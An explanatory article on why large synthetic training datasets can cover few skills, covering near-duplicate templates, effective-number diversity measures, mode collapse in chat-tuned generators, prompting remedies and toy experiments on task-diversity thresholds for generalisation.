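# Why many synthetic training examples can teach a model only a few skills, and how to measure the difference

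## Number of examples and range of skills: the basic ideas

Synthetic training data consists of examples that a program or language model writes, rather than examples that people write or collect. Developers use it to train language models in mathematics, following instructions, operating software and behaving safely. Much of its appeal is its low cost, since a generator, the program or model that writes the examples, works far faster than people do. The model that trains on the examples is the student. What the student can do after training depends heavily on how many different skills the examples require, and that number can be tiny even when the dataset is enormous.

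A template is a problem with blanks, plus a solution that works for whatever fills them. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from FinChain, a collection of financial problems. It gives a company's income tax expense for the year and the taxes the company owed at the start and end of the year, and the task is to find how much cash the company paid in tax. The solution first subtracts the opening debt from the closing debt, then subtracts the result from the expense. If the expense is $40,000 and the debt rises from $6,000 to $9,000, the company paid $37,000. The template allows 23,526 valid combinations of numbers, not counting changes to the company's name, and the same two steps solve them all.

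Suppose a developer fills in the template 10,000 times. No two of the problems are identical, but the same two subtractions solve them all. The dataset has 10,000 examples but only one kind, where a kind is a group of examples that the same procedure solves or that call for the same behaviour. The changes of company and amount are surface variation, which alters the text but not the required procedure. Examples that differ only in this way are near-duplicates.

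Surface variation can still matter to a student. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and drew 50 versions of each to test whether a model that solves a problem still solves it after the names and numbers change. Models often failed on changed versions of problems they had solved. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of versions than on its worst, although both sets required the same reasoning steps.

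A student that performs a procedure this unreliably can benefit from near-duplicates. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on versions of these word problems that it had answered wrongly, then tested it on held-out templates. Accuracy rose from 69% to 73% after training on the versions they rated easiest, and to 83% after training on an equal number of the hardest. Since all these problems combine the same four arithmetic operations, the student probably became more reliable at steps it could already do some of the time, rather than learning a new procedure.

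### What counts as one kind

Templates are a convenient but imperfect stand-in for kinds of problem, because one template can contain several kinds. A problem about flow in a pipe, for instance, needs one formula when the flow is smooth and another when it is turbulent, so changing the numbers can change the method. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of 150 engineering templates, reports that 92 of them have two or more reasoning paths, depending on the numbers. It also defines near-duplicates much more strictly, as problems with identical wording and every number within 5% of its counterpart. Under that definition, most of the 10,000 tax problems would not count as near-duplicates.

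Counting templates can also overstate the number of kinds of task, since a request to summarise an article and a request for the main points of a report may be two templates but one kind. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a set of about 1.08 billion instructions, which its generator made by filling 4.3 million templates with material from web documents, or roughly 250 instructions per template. The dataset is broad by most standards, but the number of templates in use grew only as about the 0.24 power of the number of documents, so ten times as many documents brought in about 1.7 times as many templates. Part of the slowdown may come from the generator drawing on a fixed pool of some 18 million templates. The number of distinct behaviours is presumably smaller than the number of templates.

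### How a student learns from an example

A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes these parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the student model receives a question with a finished answer, and the training program checks, token by token, how much probability the student gave to the actual next token. The program records the error as a number called the loss, which is larger when that probability is lower.

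The program then computes the gradient: the direction and size of the change that this example would make to the parameters. Strictly, the gradient points the way the loss rises fastest, so the program steps the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The next examples repeat the process. Early in the run, the tax problems push the parameters towards the two subtractions. Later ones push in much the same direction but more and more weakly, because the loss and gradient are small once the student gives the right tokens a high probability. A problem that needs a different procedure may still produce a large gradient.

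In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own attempts instead of learning from finished answers, and a program or another model scores them. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student one token at a time, while reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the whole response and shows the student which responses are better, including which to avoid. The two methods are still closely related. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that reinforcement learning uses the same gradient as supervised training, with each response weighted by its reward. The student has more freedom in how it reaches an answer, but training on 10,000 tax problems still rewards little besides the two subtractions.

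### New examples and new kinds

Developers measure what a student has learned on a test set, a group of examples that they keep out of training. Hanada gives the standard reason: a model could memorise its training data, so a perfect score on those examples would not show how well it handles new ones. The developer of the tax dataset might therefore train on 9,000 problems and test on the other 1,000. A high score would rule out plain memorisation, but because the test contains only this one calculation, the student might be unable to do anything else. To measure range, the developer needs to test the student on a held-out kind of problem, one that never appears in training.

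The two tests can give very different results. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 generators of mathematics problems, each designed around a single strategy, and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time. In one experiment, the training problems were polynomial equations that can be solved by a routine search through candidate fractions. The test equations looked similar but required a clever substitution. In most experiments of this design, accuracy rose on new problems of the trained kind but stayed near zero on problems that needed another strategy.

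When the test problems were merely harder versions of the trained kind, the picture was more mixed. On logic puzzles the student gained 61 percentage points at the difficulty it had trained on and 53 points above it. In geometry the gains were 31 points and 8. Researchers call both designs out-of-distribution tests, meaning that the test tasks differ systematically from the training data, and the label alone does not reveal whether the student had to do anything new. (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small model from 2024, so its scores are no guide to what current models can solve. The contrast between the tests is the useful part.)

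*RynnValue* (2026), a robotics paper, gives a cleaner comparison between adding examples and adding kinds of examples. Its model estimates how much time remains before a robot finishes its task. The researchers shrank the training data in two ways, keeping every task but fewer recordings of each, or keeping all the recordings but for fewer tasks, and measured the error on tasks the model had never seen. Adding tasks kept reducing the error across the whole range, with substantial gains well past the halfway point, while adding recordings of the same tasks stopped helping almost at once. The error was therefore lower when the model trained on half the recordings of every task than when it trained on all the recordings of half the tasks.

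### Variety, balance and disparity

"More kinds" describes a broad dataset only loosely. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how fields from ecology to energy policy use the word "diversity" and found the same three components in all of them. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, apply these components to collections of text.

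Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the examples are spread across them, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Stirling shows why disparity must be considered separately with the example of a community of twenty beetle species, which is less diverse than one with somewhat fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Similarly, twenty templates that all come down to subtracting one sum of money from another have variety but little disparity. Disparity also doesn't make up for poor balance. An energy supply that takes 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar sources.

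Variety depends on how the categories are defined. The same power grid counts as more varied if wind, solar, hydro, tidal and other renewable sources are separate categories than if "renewable energy" is one category. Similarly, a developer who sorts mathematics problems by topic will get a different count from one who sorts them by method of solution.

Once the kinds are settled, a single figure can combine variety and balance. The effective number is the number of equally common kinds that would be as diverse as the uneven mixture actually present. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the dataset that belong to each kind, then

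effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The sum in the denominator has a simple meaning: it is the chance that two examples, drawn at random, belong to the same kind. (Political scientists count the parties in a parliament with the same formula, so that a dozen tiny parties do not swamp the figure.)

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples from 20 templates, and each template counts as one kind. If 500 examples come from each template, each share is 0.05, its square is 0.0025, and the twenty squares add up to 0.05. The effective number is 1 / 0.05, or 20, which matches the number of templates. If instead 9,000 examples come from one template and the other nineteen share the remaining 1,000, about 53 each, the large share contributes 0.9² = 0.81 to the sum and the nineteen small ones contribute about 0.0005 between them. The effective number is then 1 / 0.8105, or about 1.2, although a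 description of the dataset could still truthfully say it has 20 templates.

Adding data can raise or lower the effective number. Doubling the dataset with another 10,000 examples from the dominant template would lower it to 1.1, while spreading the additional 10,000 evenly over the other nineteen templates would raise it to 4.6.

The formula belongs to a family known as Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, favours the version based on Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the kind of a randomly drawn example is. This version gives rare kinds more weight and puts the lopsided dataset at about 1.9, so anyone quoting an effective number should say which version they used. Both versions leave out disparity. As van Dam points out, they treat all kinds as completely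 different, so twenty kinds of beetle in equal numbers score 20.

An effective number also describes the mixture, not what the student learns from it. Fifty-three examples may be plenty to teach an easy procedure, in which case a student could learn all twenty procedures from the lopsided dataset, or they may be far too few. Only testing the student can show which is true.

### Why checks on single examples miss the problem

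Most methods for making synthetic data generate a large pool of examples and then discard the poor ones, according to *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024). Filtering works well for quality because a program or a reviewer can score each example on its own, by checking that the question makes sense and the answer is right. The quality of the dataset is then the average score. All 10,000 tax problems would pass, so the dataset would earn a perfect score.

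Diversity has no such mark, because it is a property of the whole set. The 10,001st tax problem is redundant in this dataset, but the same problem would be new in a collection of geometry problems. A reviewer who reads examples one at a time will miss this redundancy, however carefully they read. That oversight matters most for students that will face unfamiliar tasks. Havrilla and colleagues conclude from the studies they survey that quality mainly helps a student on tests that resemble its training data, while diversity mainly helps on out-of-distribution tests.

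Seeing the problem requires comparing examples with each other. Counting shared words and phrases detects only surface variation, as Su and colleagues note, so many researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that a model computes to represent a text as a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together. Embeddings can be used to detect a paraphrase that shares hardly any words with the original, but similar meaning is not the same as similar procedure. A problem about peeling onions and one about printing leaflets may need identical arithmetic and yet lie far apart. Diversity scores computed from embeddings have the same weakness.

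Anyone who trains a student model on generated data therefore faces two questions, and inspecting the examples one by one will answer neither. The first is why the data covers a narrow range of skills even when the generator is a capable language model with no template to fill in. The second is how to tell whether adding more data teaches the student new skills or only gives it more practice at the old ones.

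## Asking one language model for thousands of examples

A developer who has no template can ask a language model for a maths word problem 10,000 times. The problems will vary because the software picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Any kind of problem the model can write therefore has some chance of entering the dataset. The number of kinds that enter it depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability across them.

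### How quickly new kinds run out

Suppose a kind has probability p of turning up on each request. The chance that it never turns up in n separate requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the kinds gives

expected number of distinct kinds = Σ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

A hypothetical generator can write 50 kinds of problem. One kind makes up 80% of its output, nine others make up 2% each, and the remaining forty make up 0.05% each. The table compares this generator with one that writes all 50 kinds equally often.

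| Requests | Distinct kinds, skewed generator | Distinct kinds, even generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 10.8 | 43.4 |
| 1,000 | 25.7 | 50.0 |
| 10,000 | 49.7 | 50.0 |

The skewed curve flattens because the model produces the common kinds of example early and then keeps repeating them. After 100 requests, the next one has about a 4% chance of producing a new kind. That chance falls to about 1% after 1,000 requests and about 1 in 7,400 after 10,000.

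Even the last row overstates the variety of the skewed generator's output. Its 10,000 problems include nearly all the kinds, but about 8,000 belong to one kind, and each of the forty rare kinds has about five. The effective number of kinds is about 1.6, and asking for more problems will not raise it.

Real generators produce similar curves. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports how many of the valid answers to simple questions a small Llama model gives when prompted to list them all. The first 10 answers covered 48% of the valid ones and the first 50 covered 89%, but the first 1,000 covered only 97%. Because the prompt asks for a list, the model can take its earlier answers into account, which it can't do across separate requests.

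### Why chat-tuned models favour a few answers

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then tune it for chat, first on example answers and then on human ratings of its own answers. Tuned models give much less varied answers than base models, which researchers call mode collapse.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a predictable answer may earn a higher rating than an unusual one of the same quality. The paper calls this typicality bias and models it by splitting the rating in two:

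rating = true quality + α × log(base probability)

Here the base probability is the one the base model gives the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. (The full version has a noise term as well.) Tuning looks for the model with the highest average rating, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The weight of that penalty is β. The known solution to this problem multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(rating/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since exp((α/β) × log(base probability)) is just the base probability to the power α/β, the result is

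tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. This leaves the base probability raised to a power above 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

For example, a base model might give three equally good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At a power of 5, they are about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The chance of seeing the third answer at least once in ten requests falls from 89% under the base model to 67% at a power of 2 and 9% at a power of 5.

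Requests for training data are especially prone to this effect because they have many equally good answers. A problem about trains is no better than one about tanks of water, so familiarity can determine which one the model writes.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The answer that was more predictable to a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These estimates may count some real quality as bias, because a clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than another that is equally correct. A developer also can't put either estimate directly into the formula for the power, because the estimates use the average log-probability per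 token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

The bias also can't explain all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model, using a diversity score equal to 1 minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after tuning on example answers, and to 10.8% after tuning on preferences. More than two-thirds of the loss came in the first step, before any ratings were used.

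Some narrowing starts even earlier. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) studied three families of open models whose original training text is available. They had the models continue openings of three to five tokens from that text, then compared the results with the real continuations. For 20,000 examples, their version of the effective number was 339 for OLMo's training text, 297 for OLMo's continuations, and 219 when OLMo always chose the most likely token.

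A word count showed the same pattern. The real continuations mentioned 95 different countries and the model's mentioned 83, but the effective number of countries fell proportionally more, from 54 to 42. When the software always chose the most likely token, the UK and the United States together made up 40% of all country mentions, compared with 13% in the real text.

The shortfall also grew with sample size. For a newer 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it was about 6% at 2,500 examples and 12% at 20,000. A developer who inspects a small sample may therefore underestimate how much variety a large dataset lacks.

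### Do different models give the same answers?

The best-known measurement of repetition is in *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot use, such as writing a motto for a social media page, to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. In 79% of cases, the embeddings of one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

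Two answers can have a similarity above 0.8 without repeating the same idea. Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they offer this only as a guide to the scale, since most such pairs answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison, using answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same style. Some repetition remains after allowing for this, because the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

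To count the ideas directly, Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time and used another language model to label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and many others appeared a few times each. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the original study's own data, from 43 other models, the river's share was 90.2%.

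This resembles the skewed generator in the table, with one dominant kind and many rare ones. People may show the same pattern, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity and neither study has a matched set of human answers. Either way, a developer making training data has a problem, because most requests return the same idea.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is to change how the software picks tokens. A setting called temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results. If temperature applied to whole answers, a setting of 2 would exactly undo a power of 2 and turn 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But it applies to one token at a time, so it also raises the chance of a wrong number or a word that makes no sense.

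OLMo's continuations became roughly as varied as its training text only when Wu and Farnia raised the temperature to about 1.9. At that setting, about 7% of the output fell outside the range of the real continuations. Jiang and colleagues combined a temperature of 2 with min-p, a sampling rule meant to keep text coherent by excluding unlikely tokens. Even so, 61% of pairs of outputs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling, so its failure here is weak evidence that other remedies would fail.

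These are all measurements of text. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) also trained students on data generated at different temperatures. In one test, the student had to predict the output of a described program. Raising the generator's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the average similarity of the training examples from 0.45 to 0.37, but the student's accuracy fell from 22.9% to 20.1%, probably because the examples were of lower quality. When GPT-4o had to pick out a generated example from among three real ones, its failure rate dropped from 53% to 33% as the temperature rose, which means the generated examples became easier to tell from real ones. The student's accuracy rose in one of two other tests and fell in the other.

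### Asking for several answers at once

If you ask a model for five problems in one reply instead of making five separate requests, it can avoid repeating itself, because each problem after the first depends on the ones before it. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, asks for several answers together with the probability of each. They argue that a tuned model's most typical response to such a request is a spread of answers resembling what the base model learned. In the poem experiment, Verbalized Sampling kept the diversity score at around 30% at every stage of tuning, while the score for ordinary requests ended at 10.8%.

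The gain carried over to student models trained on the data. Zhang and colleagues had two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 1,000 competition maths questions with each type of prompt, and a third model wrote the solutions. They then trained three small students on each set and averaged their scores on three maths benchmarks. The average fell from 32.8% before training to 30.6% after training on questions from separate requests. It rose to 34.3% with questions from plain lists and to 36.1% with questions from lists with probabilities. Asking for further batches in the same conversation raised it to 37.5%.

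Each set had the same number of examples, so the improvement did not come from extra examples. However, nobody counted the kinds of question in each set, and the sets that gave better results may also have contained better questions. Asking for lists without probabilities gave about two-thirds of the improvement that lists with probabilities gave over separate requests.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* gives another reason to doubt that the probabilities matter much. When GPT-4o was simply asked for all the answers, its first 100 covered 93% of the valid ones, and asking for probabilities as well lowered that to 87%. When the instructions were in the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's general behaviour, coverage was 76% without probabilities and 78% with them.

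Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops when a model has to write too many answers at once, so they kept to five questions per request. At that rate, 1,000 questions take 200 requests. Unless those requests share a conversation, each one starts without the earlier questions, and the model goes back to the kinds it writes most often.

### Adding topics and personas to the request

Developers can also supply the variety themselves by listing attributes, such as topics, formats or levels of difficulty, and putting a different one in each request. Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested this with topics in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025). They had a language model write seven sets of 30,000 short stories, using a longer list of topics for each set, and trained student models of three sizes on each one. Students trained on sets with more topics predicted real stories better, but none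 matched a student trained on real stories. The longer lists also made the generated stories less similar to real ones. When the researchers mixed generated and real data, moderate diversity helped where real data was scarce, while high diversity did harm.

The choice of attribute is critical for teaching skills. For maths problems, a list of topics may add only surface variation, while a list of solution methods would vary the procedure used to solve them. However, someone has to know the methods first. If a language model writes the list, as one did for these stories, the list may be narrow for the same reasons as the data.

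A persona is a description of a person whose point of view the generator should take. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether detailed personas help more than brief ones. They combined 100 creative writing prompts with 100 personas, and made a short version of each persona by keeping only its first clause. For example, "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager".

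Detailed personas hardly made the text more varied than short ones did. One way Kambhatla and colleagues measured variety was by how much a program could compress the text, since repetitive text compresses more. For the larger model, DeepSeek-V3, the compression ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with a short one and 2.27 with a detailed one. Limiting the length of the answer, without a persona, lowered the ratio to 2.29. These measures mostly track wording, and Kambhatla and colleagues did not train a student model.

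Ideas may change even less than wording does. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in the persona of a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding-based diversity score more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Among answers whose idea could be identified, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers with no identifiable idea roughly doubled, which makes both comparisons less certain.

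Student experiments by Zhu, Asawa and colleagues support the same conclusion. Personas lowered the average similarity of GPT-4o's grade-school maths problems from 0.43 to 0.31, but a student trained on those problems scored 24%, compared with 22% for a student trained on problems written without personas. The researchers attributed the added variety to flavour text rather than to the content of the problems. On a set of medical questions, personas lowered the student's score from 71% to 62%.

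### Mixing several generators

Combining the output of several generators averages their probabilities. Suppose 80% of each of two generators' output is one kind of example. If the kind is the same for both, it also makes up 80% of the mixture, but if the kinds differ, the largest share falls to around 40%. Rivers are common in the output of dozens of models, which suggests that the most common kind is often the same.

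In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had either one model or four models of similar size answer about 15,000 questions and tasks, then trained student models on the answers. Students trained on the mixed answers produced less predictable text and were better at predicting human answers than students trained on a single source. Predictability was measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for the original model to predict. For the 70-billion-parameter student with the largest generators, the perplexity of its output was 1.17 after training on one source, 1.42 after training on four, and 2.41 after training on human answers.

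Every version of the data used the same tasks, and only the answers changed. The experiment therefore shows that a mixture can preserve a student's range of expression, but it did not test whether several generators would invent more kinds of task than one. Mixing also did not remove one limit. As the amount of text increased, the vocabulary of the generated text grew much more slowly than that of the human answers, whichever model wrote it.

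### Starting from a base model

If tuning causes much of the narrowing, a developer could generate data with a base model instead. Base models follow instructions less reliably, so Zhu, Asawa and colleagues use a chat-tuned model to correct each rough example the base model writes, without changing its theme. They call this method BARE (short for Base-Refine).

They tested the method on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Each generator wrote 1,000 new problems from three real examples. A student model with one billion parameters trained on them and then answered 500 test questions. The student scored 21.8% before training. Training on data from a 70-billion-parameter chat-tuned Llama model lowered its score to 17.8%, while data from the base version of the same model left it at about 22.5%. The score rose to 29.8% when the chat-tuned model corrected the base model's problems,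 and to 35.8% when GPT-4o corrected them. Training on a sample of 1,000 real problems gave 26.6%.

The difference between 17.8% and 22.5% is uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists the score for the chat-tuned Llama data as 22.4%, which would leave the base model no advantage on its own. A version of the experiment in which a chat-tuned model also wrote the first drafts gives a stronger comparison. The student then scored 25.4% with the Llama corrector and 30.8% with GPT-4o, about five points less than with drafts from the base model. With only 500 test questions, each score has a margin of error of around four points.

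The full set of maths results shows how loosely text diversity and student accuracy are connected.

| Source of the 1,000 maths problems | Average similarity | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate requests | 0.43 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, shown earlier problems and told to differ | 0.40 | 17% |
| GPT-4o, several problems per request | 0.35 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, personas | 0.31 | 24% |
| 8B base model | 0.31 | 19% |
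| 70B base model | 0.31 | 22% |
| 70B chat-tuned model, corrected by GPT-4o | 0.42 | 31% |
| 8B base model, corrected by GPT-4o | 0.30 | 33% |
| 70B base model, corrected by GPT-4o | 0.30 | 36% |

Datasets with a similarity of about 0.3 gave scores from 19% to 36%. Having GPT-4o correct the problems raised accuracy far more than any change in similarity did, which suggests that many of the uncorrected problems were too flawed to be useful. The last three rows suggest that variety still helps once the examples are sound.

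The base model's advantage also depends on having very few real examples. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues repeated the test with larger pools of real problems, showing the generator three randomly chosen ones with each request. With around 100 problems in the pool, data from the chat-tuned model was about as useful as data from BARE, presumably because the real problems supplied the variety the chat-tuned model lacked.

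## Small experiments in which every task can be counted

Nobody knows exactly how many kinds of problem a set of model-written maths questions contains. Some researchers therefore use artificial tasks, which a program can create in any number. They can then run a fixed-budget comparison, an experiment that keeps the number of examples constant and varies only how many kinds of task they cover.

### Rewriting strings of letters

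Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small language models to follow search-and-replace rules. Each example gives the model a rule and a string of letters, and the model has to replace the leftmost match. *Only-IF* (2024), a follow-up by the same three researchers, gives the example of applying the rule aa → bac to the string caaba, which produces cbacba. Under the rule iss → art, "mississippi" becomes "martissippi", because only the first match changes.

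Each rule counts as one kind. The students were six-layer versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and started from random parameters. Each trained on one million examples, so a student with 200 rules had 5,000 examples of each, and one with 100,000 rules had ten. The test used only rules that had not appeared in training.

Students trained on fewer than 300 rules never succeeded on unseen ones, however many examples of each rule they had. Students trained on 1,000 rules or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change came suddenly, at around 400 rules. (The researchers also refer to a cut-off of 500, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

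Another version included strings that the rule didn't match, which the student had to copy unchanged. Students that had trained on only a few rules copied every string. Such a student would score 50% on a test where half the strings need no change, even if it couldn't apply any new rules.

Real datasets rarely have equal numbers of each kind of example, so Zhang, Wang and Charton also tried sets in which a few rules were very common and most were rare. With 1,000 rules, accuracy on unseen rules dropped steeply once the counts became too uneven, but with 10,000 or 100,000 rules it hardly changed. The researchers attribute the drop to rare rules contributing very little, so that an uneven set of 1,000 rules works like an even set of fewer than 500.

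That explanation may be incomplete, because the dominance of the common rules may hurt performance more than the scarcity of the others. *Only-IF* describes a rule as barely represented if it makes up less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 1,000 examples out of a million. Yet students did well with far fewer examples per rule when the data was spread evenly across rules.

Training on many rules was also not enough if the rules were too alike. In one experiment, every rule used strings with repeated letters, such as aaabbbccc. In others, the rules used repeated patterns, such as abcabc, or mirrored patterns. Students trained on one of these families could apply new rules from the same family, but their accuracy on less restricted rules was zero. Combining repeated letters with repeated patterns didn't help. Students trained on all three families succeeded on less restricted rules if they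 had seen more than 500 rules.

The cut-off also depends partly on variation in the strings that leaves the rule unchanged. Zhang, Wang and Charton varied how many times the pattern occurred in each training string, then tested the models on strings with 1 to 20 occurrences. Among models trained on 500 rules, those whose training strings all had the same number of occurrences scored between 0% and 7%, while those trained on a mixture of five different numbers scored 62%. With 1,000 rules, the scores were 28% to 71% for a single number and 94% for the mixture.

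### Regression from examples in the prompt

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied how this ability depends on the number of tasks in training. The models were transformers, the type of network used in most language models, but they worked with numbers instead of words.

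Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w₁ to w₈. An input is another list of eight numbers, x₁ to x₈, and the output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

Each prompt contained up to 16 inputs with their outputs, all from one task, and the student predicted each output from the pairs before it. This is like working out the prices of eight goods from a series of shopping baskets and slightly inaccurate bills. Training used a fixed pool of tasks, but every example had fresh inputs and noise, so the number of tasks and the number of examples could vary separately.

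Raventós and colleagues compared the students with two mathematical predictors. The first knows every task in the training pool and nothing else. It estimates the hidden numbers by taking a weighted average of the training tasks, with

weight of a task ∝ exp(−sum of its squared errors on the prompt / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the prompt well get most of the weight. No predictor can do better on the training tasks.

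The second predictor is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to noisy data. It works from the prompt alone and allows for any task. When a task is a single number, its estimate is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the training pool contains just two such tasks, 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. The new task is 2.5. For simplicity, every input in the prompt is 1 and every output happens to be 2.5.

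| Pairs in the prompt | Weighted average of training tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.22 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.46 |

The weighted average approaches 3, the nearest task in the pool, and more pairs only bring it closer to 3. Ridge regression starts further from the right answer but approaches it as pairs are added. If the task had been 3, the weighted average would have been almost exactly right after one pair, while ridge regression would have given 2.40.

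With up to about 64 training tasks, the students behaved like the weighted average, doing well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the main model, which had eight layers, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller model. At the main model's threshold, the weighted average was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the students weren't just interpolating between the tasks in the pool.

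More examples of the same tasks can't explain the move toward ridge regression. Training measures error only on tasks in the pool, where the weighted average gives the lowest possible error, so extra examples push the student closer to that average. When Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of examples, students trained on 1,024 to 16,384 tasks moved away from ridge regression.

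Above the threshold, however, the same increase moved students closer to ridge regression, even though the weighted average would still have given a lower training error. Near-duplicates therefore made the small pools worse at preparing students for new tasks and the large pools better at it.

### Is there a fixed threshold?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same change of behaviour in regression and in two other artificial settings. They explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A predictor that memorises the training tasks fits them better, but it has to store them all. A general one fits them less well but is simpler. Their formula is

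preference for memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × loss advantage − complexity penalty

Here N is the number of training steps, and the loss advantage is how much better memorising does on the training tasks. The penalty grows with the number of tasks. After the researchers fitted three constants (γ, α and one inside the penalty), the formula predicted the students' outputs very closely, including under conditions they hadn't used for the fit.

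Because the first term grows with N, a student can learn the general method early and lose it later. The time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the earlier finding that students above the threshold only get closer to the general method. In their experiments, students with many tasks still moved slowly towards memorising. Wider networks also memorised more, as if the penalty on complexity were smaller for them.

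*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found two thresholds instead of one. Each task was a Markov chain, which generates a sequence from ten possible states, with the probability of each state depending on the one before it. To predict the next state, a student can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's memorised probabilities. It can also count how often each state has followed the current one so far in the sequence, which works even for chains it has never seen.

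The first threshold, at about 94 chains, depends on whether the network memorises the chains or learns to count first. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while learning to count takes about the same time however many there are. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Of 64 students trained on 94 chains, some learned to count early and the rest still hadn't after 50,000 steps. When the researchers made counting slower to learn, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose tenfold.

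The second threshold is a limit on capacity, which Gibson and colleagues estimate at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the network learns to count and later switches to memorising. Above the second, it can't store enough of the chains for memorising to take over, so it should keep counting however long it trains. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how long the counting stage lasted with fewer chains. In a simplified version of the network, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised chain into predictions cut the limit tenfold.

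Both studies suggest that a bigger model needs more tasks before it permanently stops memorising. Raventós and colleagues had seen part of this effect. Making their small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, but making their main model wider didn't.

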